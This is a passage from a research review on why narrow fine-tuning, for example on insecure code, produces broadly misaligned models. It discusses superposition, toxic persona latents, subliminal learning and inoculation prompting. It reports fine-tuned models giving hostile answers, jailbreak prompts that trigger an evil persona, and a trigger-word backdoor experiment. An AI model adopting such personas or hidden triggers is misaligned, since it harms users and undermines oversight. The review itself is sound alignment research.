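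The derivation assumes that features are linear directions. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always hold, since some models represent dates on a circle. They also use the same dictionary of latents before and after fine-tuning.

Some evidence supports using a single dictionary. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the versions that developers had fine-tuned for conversation. The share of variation that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 5 percentage points when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 points when the model changed too. However, on tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10 to 50 per cent of the active latents were the same. Galichin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents fire.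 But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each latent keeps its meaning.

The derivation also assumes that each latent reads and writes along the same direction. If the encoder direction eⱼ differs from the decoder direction dⱼ, the change in latent j's reading is α (eⱼ · dᵢ) instead. Liu and Deng found that the two directions differ considerably in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, so the overlap between two decoder directions in that model does not reliably show how much one latent would activate the other.

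A larger gap is that fine-tuning changes weights, and the resulting change in activations depends on the prompt. The derivation describes what happens when activations move along dᵢ, but doesn't show that training on code would move them that way on a question about marriage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the changes on training prompts and on evaluation questions were moderately to highly similar. They were more similar when the two sets of prompts had activations in overlapping subspaces. This supports the idea that the change carries over to other prompts, though it doesn't identify an individual feature responsible.

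### Latents for insecure code and toxic language

Minegishi and colleagues tested their explanation on five open models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. One insecure example gives every user of a computer full access to a file, while a secure example lets only the owner read it. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

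Each model then answered eight open questions, such as what it would wish for and how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for agreement with human values. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for agreement with human values.

To find latents for insecure code, they gave the model code samples followed by a request to classify each one as insecure or secure. They recorded the latents active at the last token and selected the 100 whose activity correlated most strongly with the insecure label. They selected 100 latents for secure code the same way. For toxic language, they compared texts with a toxicity score of at least 0.9 with texts that scored 0.1 or less, and again selected 100 latents.

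They then averaged the largest cosine similarities between latents in different groups. The table gives these averages and the number of misaligned answers after each kind of fine-tuning. The original models gave no misaligned answers.

| Model | Secure–toxic similarity | Insecure–toxic similarity | Misaligned after secure code | Misaligned after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
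| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, the latents for insecure code were closer to the toxic latents than those for secure code were. Incorrect advice gave a similar result. In Gemma 2 2B, latents for incorrect health, career and legal advice had similarities of 0.254 to 0.280 with the toxic latents, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice.

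Minegishi and colleagues also tracked Gemma 2 2B during training. On the evaluation questions, its activations moved towards both the insecure and the toxic latents as it gave more misaligned answers. Spillover would produce this pattern, but so would any process that made the model more hostile, even if the two groups of latents didn't overlap.

It is also unclear how well the toxic latents represent misalignment. In Gemma 2 2B, they mainly promote swear words, but the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers included a plan to abolish taxes and start a cult, and a claim that women should not hold power. A stronger tendency to swear wouldn't explain these answers, so the latents could explain them only if they also represented something broader.

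### Is the overlap accidental?

The 1/√d rule gives the typical overlap between two random directions, but the similarities in the table are averages of maximum values. The largest of 100 random overlaps is typically about 2.5/√d, which is about 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B, with its 4,096 dimensions. Minegishi and colleagues don't report this comparison. The estimate is rough because real latents are not randomly arranged.

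Llama's secure–toxic similarity of 0.045 is close to this estimate, while its insecure–toxic similarity of 0.303 is nearly eight times the estimate. For widths between 2,000 and 5,000 dimensions, chance would give between 0.035 and 0.056, and the secure–toxic figures for all three Gemma models fall in that range. The gpt-oss figure of 0.076 is somewhat higher than expected. The width of its SAE implies about 2,900 dimensions, for which chance would give 0.046.

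The toxic latents therefore overlap with the secure-code latents about as much as unrelated directions would, but much more with the insecure-code latents. This makes gradient spillover more plausible, because an overlap of 0.3 can transmit an effect that an overlap of 0.04 could not. It also makes an accidental mixture less likely, since features that overlap only because the network lacks room should do so at close to chance levels.

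Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the two subjects occur together in the training data because people often discuss bad coding practices in informal forums, where emotional or abusive language is common. The network might then give the subjects similar directions, as it might with "December" and "Christmas". In that case, the overlap would reflect a real association that people had overlooked. Minegishi and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't measure how often the subjects occur together.

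The selection method could also produce some of the similarity. The researchers ask the model for a verdict and record the latents just before it answers. Some of the selected latents may represent a general judgment that something is bad, which could apply equally to insecure code, incorrect advice and abusive text. The automatic labels of eight insecure-code latents don't suggest this, since they cover topics such as file paths, user permissions and scientific measurements, but these are only eight of the 100.

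The same latent might also appear in both groups, since Minegishi and colleagues don't say that they excluded such cases. A latent has a similarity of 1 with itself, so a few duplicates could greatly raise the average. If the other latents were at the secure–toxic level, about 17 shared latents out of 100 would produce Gemma 2 2B's 0.209, and about 27 would produce Llama's 0.303. A shared latent would also link the domains differently, because a single unit would respond in both, without spillover between neighbouring directions. That latent could be polysemantic or could represent a meaning common to both domains. Publishing the number of shared latents would show how much they contribute.

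The overlap is largest in the early layers. When Arad and colleagues steered early-layer latents in Gemma 2, they found little recognisable effect on the output. Changes to the layers with the most overlap may therefore not be the ones that most directly affect the model's answers.

### Does more overlap lead to more misalignment?

The relationship between overlap and misalignment is much weaker across the five models than the comparison of secure and insecure code might suggest. Llama has the highest insecure–toxic similarity but gave 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss has a similarity of only 0.168 and gave 81. The correlation between similarity and the number of misaligned answers is about 0.03. Subtracting the misaligned answers that followed training on secure code makes the correlation slightly negative.

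Five models are too few to rule out a relationship. The SAEs also differ in design and size, so the similarities measured with them may not be directly comparable, and the same training may strengthen the target feature by different amounts in different models. But these differences mean that the overlap measured here cannot be used to predict how badly a new model will behave.

Within the Gemma family, similarity and misalignment both fall as the models grow. This would be better evidence if the models differed only in overlap. Larger models might resist the training for other reasons, and three models cannot separate the effects of size and overlap. The trend with size also breaks down for bad advice:

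| Subject of the incorrect advice | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 297 | 546 | 22 |
| Career | 419 | 503 | 14 |
| Legal | 347 | 538 | 28 |

These figures are again counts of misaligned answers. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 2-billion-parameter model on all three subjects, although it had done better after training on insecure code. Minegishi and colleagues don't state the total number of answers behind each count, so the counts can't be converted into rates or compared with GPT-4o's 20 per cent.

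Another difficulty is that training Gemma 2 2B on secure code produced 56 misaligned answers, compared with 97 for insecure code, even though the secure–toxic overlap was close to chance. Spillover into the toxic latents can hardly explain these 56 answers. Fine-tuning a small model on code may have weakened its ordinary behaviour in some other way, which could also account for many of the 97 answers after training on insecure code.

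#### Removing the data closest to the toxic latents

Minegishi and colleagues also used overlap to choose which training data to remove. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the samples whose representations were closest to the toxic latents, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the rest. They compared this filter with random removal and with removal based on a language model's ratings of how dangerous each sample was. Perplexity measures how well the fine-tuned model predicts insecure code, and lower values mean better prediction.

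| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 87 | 1.70 |
| Half removed at random | 84 | 1.77 |
| Filtered by the language model | 59 | 1.82 |
| Half closest to toxic latents removed | 57 | 1.76 |

Filtering out samples by their similarity to the toxic latents reduced misaligned answers by 34.5 per cent, far more than removing samples at random did. In Gemma 2 9B, the filter reduced misaligned answers from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced them only to 53. Similarity to the toxic latents therefore helps identify the harmful samples.

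This doesn't show that the samples cause harm through overlap. A filter that recognised insecure code by any means could work just as well if it removed the same samples. The language model used no information about the directions of latents, yet it left only two more misaligned answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training on the filtered data also produced about as many misaligned answers as training on secure code alone (57 compared with 56), so the filter may simply have removed most of the insecure samples. However, the filtered model's perplexity on insecure code was about the same as that of the model trained on a random half, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Knowing the proportions of secure and insecure code in the remaining data would help to settle this.

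Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as primarily correlational. They did not vary the overlap between features to see whether misalignment changed with it. They also suggest, but did not test, that spillover might explain subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers.

### Spillover without features

Fine-tuning can affect unrelated inputs even if nobody can identify overlapping features. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove this for a broad class of models by analysing how outputs depend on weights.

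The idea is simplest with one training example. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output for input x, a list of how much the output would change if each weight increased slightly. To change the output for x₁ by r with the smallest possible change in the weights, training moves the weights along g(x₁). For small changes, the output for another input x₂ then changes by about

Δf(x₂) ≈ r [g(x₁) · g(x₂)] / ‖g(x₁)‖²

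If both gradients have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.3, changing the first output by 2 changes the second by 0.6. The formula resembles the one for gradient spillover, but the vectors are gradients in weight space instead of feature directions in activation space.

With several training examples, the weights move mainly within the space spanned by those examples' gradients, called the fine-tuning tangent space. To define the overlap γ, Awasthi and colleagues take each weight change of length one in this space and average the squared change in output it causes over the other inputs. The smallest of these averages is γ². If γ is above zero, every direction in the space changes the output for at least some of the other inputs.

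Training must move the weights far enough to correct its own examples. If the required corrections have a total size of ‖r‖ and a weight change of length one can correct them by at most σ, the weights must move by roughly ‖r‖/σ or more. This movement also changes the outputs for other inputs, which gives the lower bound

average squared change ≥ c (γ‖r‖/σ)²

where c is a constant. Keeping the weights close to their starting values doesn't avoid the effect, because the proof already assumes that they move only a little.

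The proof holds only under narrow conditions. It assumes that training reduces squared error, whereas language models usually learn by maximising the probability of the correct tokens. It also applies to small fine-tuning sets, and the bound weakens as the number of examples grows, because a larger tangent space is more likely to contain a direction that barely affects the other inputs. Minegishi and colleagues trained for more than 300 steps of 16 examples each, or about 5,000 in total. The experiments that Awasthi and colleagues describe in most detail used fine-tuning sets of 32 or 100 examples.

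Those experiments used linear models and small neural networks, including one with a single attention layer. Awasthi and colleagues created two groups of inputs, each concentrated near its own six-dimensional subspace, and varied how many dimensions the subspaces shared. After initial training on both groups, they changed the labels of some inputs from the first group and fine-tuned the models on those inputs. The outputs for the second group changed more when the subspaces shared more dimensions. Penalising large weight changes made the weights move less, but the second group's outputs still changed substantially when the overlap was high.

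They also tested whether inputs closer to the training examples are more vulnerable. In this experiment, both groups of inputs had the same average, but the second was more spread out. Spillover grew as the second group's inputs became more distant, so closeness did not explain it. This is not very surprising, at least for the linear model, because more widely spread inputs contain larger numbers, so the same weight change produces a larger change in the output.

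Awasthi and colleagues consider their result a plausible explanation for emergent misalignment, but say that it needs testing in real language models. The bound concerns only the size of the change, so it doesn't predict that training on insecure code would make answers hostile rather than shorter or less accurate, for example.

A change in unrelated answers after fine-tuning is not by itself evidence of superposition, because gradients can overlap for other reasons. For example, every prompt might activate a common feature for answering a user's request. Training on insecure code could attach a harmful tendency to that feature, and the tendency would then appear on other subjects even if the features for code and toxicity were at right angles.

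### Which latents does fine-tuning change?

If gradient spillover is common, fine-tuning should often alter latents unrelated to the task. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for such changes in Gemma 3 1B. He fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. He then found the main directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations, moved the original model's activations along those directions and recorded which latents switched on or off.

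A language model sorted the affected latents into seven categories according to their descriptions. One category, "collateral", contained very specific or seemingly irrelevant subjects. In layer 22 of the model trained to call tools, the share of collateral latents fell from 42.5 to 12.0 per cent as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 262,000 latents. The full results are less uniform. Each cell gives the percentage and, in brackets, the number of collateral latents out of all those examined:

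| Task and layer | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | 262,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, layer 22 | 42.5 (17 of 40) | 26.0 (13 of 50) | 12.0 (6 of 50) |
| Mathematics, layer 22 | 36.7 (11 of 30) | 33.3 (10 of 30) | 15.0 (3 of 20) |
| Refusals, layer 22 | 40.0 (4 of 10) | 20.0 (2 of 10) | 10.0 (1 of 10) |
| Logical inference, layer 22 | 30.0 (3 of 10) | 20.0 (2 of 10) | 30.0 (3 of 10) |
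| Mathematics, layer 7 | 30.0 (3 of 10) | 50.0 (5 of 10) | 50.0 (5 of 10) |

Chopra suggests that a small dictionary combines unrelated concepts in the same latent, while a larger one separates them. If so, some apparent side effects of fine-tuning come from the SAE. Suppose one latent responds to both tool calls and medieval history, but is labelled only "medieval history". Fine-tuning on tool calls would then seem to disturb the model's representation of history, even if the network represented the two subjects separately. A larger dictionary with a latent for each subject would remove the apparent side effect.

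The counts are too small to establish this. In many of the comparisons, a single latent accounts for 10 percentage points, and the trend doesn't hold for logical inference or for mathematics in layer 7. The language model was also told to choose "collateral" for anything unrelated to an assistant's abilities, so the category partly reflects what the descriptions didn't explain.

Other unexpected changes still appeared with the largest dictionary. In layer 22, 40 per cent of the affected latents had descriptions related to code after training on logical inference, and 25 per cent did after training on mathematics, although neither task involved programming. These latents may respond to formal structure as well as code, which would make the connection less surprising. Chopra measured changes in latents, not behaviour, so the results don't show whether the fine-tuned models wrote code differently.

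#### Predicting transfer between subjects

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, linked changes in latents to changes in performance. Before fine-tuning begins, their two-step, SAE-based transferability score estimates how much fine-tuning on one subject will affect another.

First, the researchers give the original model a few solved problems from the planned training data and find the 100 latents whose activity changes most. They predict that fine-tuning will alter these latents. In a test with 817 mathematics problems, 57 of them were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning.

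Second, they measure how active those latents are on text from another subject. If D is the set of predicted latents and hⱼ(x) is the activity of latent j on input x, the basic score is

score = average over x of Σⱼ∈D hⱼ(x)

A second version measures how much the same latents change when the model is given solved examples from the other subject. Both versions use only the original model.

The team fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the mathematics problems and tested them on questions from 14 subjects. Nearly all the scores fell. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell by 9.8 per cent on engineering but only 0.2 per cent on law. Even mathematics scores fell in two of the three models. The correlation between the transferability score and the size of the change was above 0.6 for the basic version and above 0.75 for the second.

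These correlations probably overstate how well the score works in general. The researchers calculated them using only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle usually makes a correlation look stronger. The score also predicts only the size of a change, not whether performance will improve or worsen. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of example answers, the score predicted changes poorly unless they replaced the predicted latents with those that had actually changed.

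The score measures whether the same latents are active in both subjects, not whether different latents have overlapping directions. It can therefore predict transfer equally well through a polysemantic latent or through a latent that represents a skill both subjects need. Shared skills explain many of these results better. Engineering, chemistry and physics, which all involve calculation, showed the largest falls in Qwen, while law and history hardly changed. The forecasts were also more accurate with SAEs whose latents the researchers considered less mixed.

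## Could a shared meaning explain these links instead?

Shared skills may explain much of the transfer between school subjects, and a shared character could similarly explain emergent misalignment. A careless or malicious author might write both insecure code and hostile opinions, so a model that represents such authors could connect the two without any accidental overlap. Other links seem to need no shared meaning. They may come from two models' initial weights or from overlaps in the output vocabulary.

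### The toxic persona latent

The most detailed evidence for a shared character comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Both kinds of training led to malicious answers on unrelated questions. To find what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.

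They ran 44 open questions through the models and measured how much each latent's average activity had risen after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. For the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, they looked for the greatest steering strength that kept incoherence at or below 10 per cent. They then selected the ten with the most control over misalignment.

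The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), particularly those that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. When one of these jailbreaks is compared with an ordinary request, the latent is more active on the jailbreak 96 per cent of the time.

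Strengthening the latent made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, the steered model answered with unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the fine-tuned copies in the opposite direction suppressed their misaligned answers. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, the latent was already more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

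The texts that activate the toxic persona latent include wartime pilots boasting about their attacks, sexist remarks by public figures and requests for offensive jokes. They share a kind of speaker, although their topics differ, and steering with the latent makes the model write like that kind of speaker. "Coffee" and "coffin", by contrast, are alike only in spelling. The latent is therefore a better example of an abstract feature than of an accidental mixture.

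Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning would strengthen the latent. Steering the original model with it improved the model's predictions of the text in every incorrect-advice dataset and worsened them for almost every correct-advice dataset. Training on bad advice therefore strengthens the latent directly, rather than through another feature, as gradient spillover would.

The test doesn't fully exclude spillover, because steering along the toxic direction also strengthens any overlapping feature for bad advice, and that alone might improve the predictions. Researchers could check this by steering with only the part of the toxic direction that is orthogonal to the features for bad advice.

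One persona also doesn't explain all the changes in behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a satire latent did increase factual errors. Six of the ten latents concern sarcasm or something similar, such as satirical bad advice. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour, and the pattern after training on insecure code differed most from the others.

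### Loss of the helpful assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some latents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The latent with the largest drop responds to explanatory text and is most active at the marker that opens an assistant's turn. Restoring its activity by steering brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, and incoherence was also below 1 per cent. Many of the other latents that reduced misalignment concern practical advice or answers to questions.

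Steering against many of these latents did little to make the original model misaligned, whereas steering with the toxic persona latent could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in misaligned models. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. Spillover can weaken features too, but it doesn't by itself explain why so many of the weakened features belong to the same helpful character.

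### A persona subspace that precedes fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a character of this kind in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) describing the speaker as dangerously reckless, and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activations on it came from the description. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

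The measure of overlap between two subspaces runs from 0 to 1, and random subspaces of this size would score about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. The average overlap across the four subjects was 0.513. Some of this overlap is expected, because the model received similar descriptions of the speaker in every subject. A contrast between writing styles gave a higher overlap, 0.801. However, the persona and style subspaces were mostly separate, with an overlap of 0.182.

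Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned, while adding a random direction produced no misaligned answers.

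These interventions are strong evidence that the subspace matters, but it is less clear what the subspace represents. The model trained without it also failed to learn the narrow harmful task, with its score falling from 0.902 to zero, so removing the subspace may have left the model unable to depict any bad character. When Nadaf removed it from a model that was already misaligned, only about 36 per cent of the misalignment disappeared.

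#### Training together or adding weights

A different explanation is that narrow training causes many small side effects, which accumulate in the weights. Nadaf tested this by building two models from bad data in four subjects. The first was trained on all four subjects together. For the second, Nadaf trained a separate LoRA adapter on each subject, using as much data as that subject had in the mixture, and then added the four adapters together without further training. If each subject caused its own side effects and these simply added up, the two models should behave alike.

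The measure was the average log-probability of a set of misaligned answers, in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies the probability of an answer by e, or about 2.7. Joint training raised the average by 128.2 nats, about 12.6 more than the 115.6 from the merged adapters. Nadaf interpreted the difference as a sign that the subjects reinforce one another during training, as they would if each provided evidence about the same author.

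This is weak evidence against superposition. A mixture of harmless data raised the same log-probability by 115.2 nats, so about nine tenths of the increase did not depend on bad content. Adding the adapters together also removed much of their effect, since the merged model scored below three of the four adapters on their own. The comparison therefore rules out only a simple account in which finished updates add up. During joint training, spillover between overlapping features could build up differently, because each update starts from the weights left by the previous ones.

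The result reverses when the comparison includes aligned answers. The log-probability of aligned answers rose by 83.9 nats after joint training but by only 62.1 in the merged model. Joint training therefore increased the advantage of misaligned over aligned answers by about 9 nats less than merging did. The bad mixture still scored higher than the harmless mixture, but by 6.3 nats instead of 13.0.

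Nadaf also concluded that spreading a fixed amount of bad data across more subjects increases misalignment, but then partly withdrew the claim. In the generated answers, the four-subject mixture led to 26.9 per cent misalignment, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for single subjects, but this difference could be due to chance. A mixture of only two subjects, code and finance, led to 41.0 per cent. Nadaf therefore says that the claim about the number of subjects depends on the log-probabilities alone.

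### Character as a hidden variable

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for the same explanation in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. "Latent" here means hidden and doesn't refer to an SAE latent. They argue that fine-tuning changes a general disposition that affects answers on every subject, and that the character displayed in the training data matters more than errors in the data.

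Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on questions about health, careers and cars. In one version the answers gave incorrect advice, and in another, GPT-5 answered as an evil assistant. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell after training on incorrect advice but hardly changed after training on the evil answers, so damaged knowledge can't explain the misalignment.

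The comparison is less informative about how a narrow fault spreads, because the evil answers are openly malicious and the model therefore trains on thousands of examples of the behaviour that later appears elsewhere. Misalignment was also nearly absent after incorrect advice, whereas in GPT-4o incorrect advice had a stronger effect than insecure code.

A further experiment shows that training can connect a surface pattern to a character. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious examples that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 harmless examples without it. The models then expressed the malicious character mainly when the trigger was present. This link could have formed without any accidental overlap before training. The model's activations also lay further along a direction for evil when the answers were more evil, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence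 is correlational.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A shared meaning is a less natural explanation for subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that, for example, it loves owls, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers and separators. A second copy of the model, the "student", trains on these lists without the prompt and may afterwards name owls as its favourite animal.

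The lists contain a real signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) compares methods of searching for prompts that make such lists more probable. One method recovered a prompt about a passionate love of owls, but another found one about enthusiasm for bumblebees.

#### Shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly between models that began with the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the explanation that training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

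The argument is simple for one small step. Let Δ_T be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let g be the gradient of the output for a training input. The teacher's output differs from the original model's by about g · Δ_T. A student that starts with the original weights and learns to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

Δ_S = η (g · Δ_T) g

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

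Δ_S · Δ_T = η (g · Δ_T)²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the student starts with different weights, its gradient is different and this is no longer guaranteed. The argument assumes that the teacher's weights have changed slightly, so it applies only loosely to a teacher that has been given a prompt instead.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an extreme case. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and also produces extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student network trains only on the extra outputs the teacher produces in response to random noise, yet it becomes better at recognising digits. The two sets of outputs interact only through the layers they share, so the link between noise and digits doesn't require a shared concept.

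Tang and colleagues have since found weaker transfer between models with different starting weights. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with controls that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students whose probability of naming the target animal exceeded that of every control, and the median increase among those students:

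| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
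| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights therefore help but are not necessary. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped more than sharing the weights, which suggests that models can learn some of the same associations between numbers and animals from similar data.

#### How robust is the effect?

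Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as an artefact of LoRA. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a preference for cats transferred to the student best with small adapters, while preferences for owls and eagles needed larger ones. Very large adapters weakened the effect, and full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, eliminated it. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect in a Pythia model with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites another study in which transfer occurred at every adapter size after the researchers adjusted the learning rate and amount of data.

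The effect also depends on the prompt. At one adapter size, Nief and colleagues raised the share of answers containing "wolf" from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent when they used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. When they tested with a ChatGPT prompt instead, the share was only 19.9 per cent. Applying the adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. The student had apparently learned to add the preference when a familiar word appeared in the prompt. This is consistent with the student learning a single direction that imitates the teacher's prompt, but it doesn't explain why number lists would teach that direction.

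### Token entanglement

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that certain animals and numbers are linked in the output vocabulary. A model usually has far more tokens than dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles. If the direction for "087" overlaps with the one for "owl", a teacher that favours owls will also output "087" more often. A student that learned to output "087" more often could then become more likely to output "owl". This is a form of superposition, but the overlap is between output directions rather than within a latent that responds to two subjects.

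*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) provides a controlled test, using a teacher with a favourite digit. The experimenters varied the direction from which they read the student's preference for that digit. The preference was stronger along directions that overlapped more with those of neighbouring tokens (rank correlation 0.73), and absent along a direction at right angles to them. This supports transfer through overlapping output directions. However, 36 of the digit's 40 nearest neighbours were other numbers, so the experiment does not show that the directions for numbers overlap with those for owls.

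The evidence for animals is weaker. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, told Llama models that they loved a particular number and then asked for their favourite animal. Across 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, the average correlation between the overlap of the output directions and the animal's score was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The overlap would account for only about 4 and 1 per cent of the variation in the scores, respectively. In two small Qwen models, which split long numbers into several tokens, the correlation for three-digit numbers was about −0.05.

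Velmurugan did not train any students, so these results limit how well token entanglement can explain the models' answers to prompts, but they do not settle what happens in training. In work that did involve training, Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on the few tokens at which the teacher's bias changes its prediction. Nief and colleagues report that ignoring those tokens during training eliminates the effect.

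#### Do some numbers lie near owls?

Minegishi and colleagues suggested that spillover might explain subliminal learning. If so, features for certain numbers would overlap with a feature for owls, and training on those numbers would strengthen both. The numbers would have to be specific ones, because students trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference for owls don't acquire that preference.

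Some of the evidence fits accidental overlap. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random one drawn at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. In Pythia, these artificial lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer, so the frequencies of individual numbers can transmit much of the preference. Transfer was also strongest between identical models, as expected if accidental overlaps depend on the starting weights.

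In OLMo, however, the artificial lists produced only 5 to 36 per cent of the transfer. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in instruction-tuned models, so order or context must sometimes matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this sensitivity by treating the teacher as a nearly random network, in which small changes to the data remove the signal.

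The conjecture fits best if it is limited to a few numbers near "owl" in some models. It is untested as a claim about features, because none of these experiments measures the overlap between a latent for a number and a latent for owls. Shared starting weights would produce transfer between identical models even without this overlap.

### Old bird names

Betley and colleagues use the term "weird generalization" for another surprising effect of narrow fine-tuning. In an example that Nief and colleagues cite, Betley's team fine-tuned models on archaic bird names, and the models sometimes answered other questions in the persona of someone from the period when those names were used.

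Shared meaning is a plausible explanation because the names are evidence of when their author lived. A model can learn the names one by one, or it can strengthen a feature for the period, which makes all of them more likely at once. The stronger feature would also affect answers about medicine or travel. This connection is obvious to a person who reads the data, unlike the link between numbers and owls.

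The names also share a surface pattern, their old-fashioned wording. A latent for archaic language could make other answers sound old without changing what they claim. If a model described outdated technology as new, in modern English, a feature for the period would be a better explanation. Researchers could use an SAE to help tell the two apart by steering with each kind of latent and comparing the effects on the answers' content and style.

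### What each account predicts

The polysemantic and shared-meaning explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when the model receives an innocent or explicit reason for bad training data. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues largely removed emergent misalignment by presenting the same insecure code as material for a security course. This result fits the idea that the model had inferred a malicious author, since the new context would block that inference. The change should have made little difference if the code itself activated a feature that happened to overlap with toxicity.

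Nadaf's own fine-tunes didn't reproduce the contrast. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational version. At the first training step, insecure code shifted the model further towards misaligned answers than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the shift that both had in common.

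A related method, inoculation prompting, openly describes the bad behaviour in prompts that elicit it during fine-tuning, then omits those prompts when the model is in use (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026). *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code under the instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant showed almost no emergent misalignment by default. The prompt already accounts for the bad code, so learning to produce it requires less change to the model's usual character.

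The link did not disappear completely. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and prompts that mentioned writing insecure or secure code did so to some degree. Inoculation therefore made the behaviour depend on context. Spillover could also be consistent with this if the added prompt reduced how much training had to strengthen the insecure-code feature.

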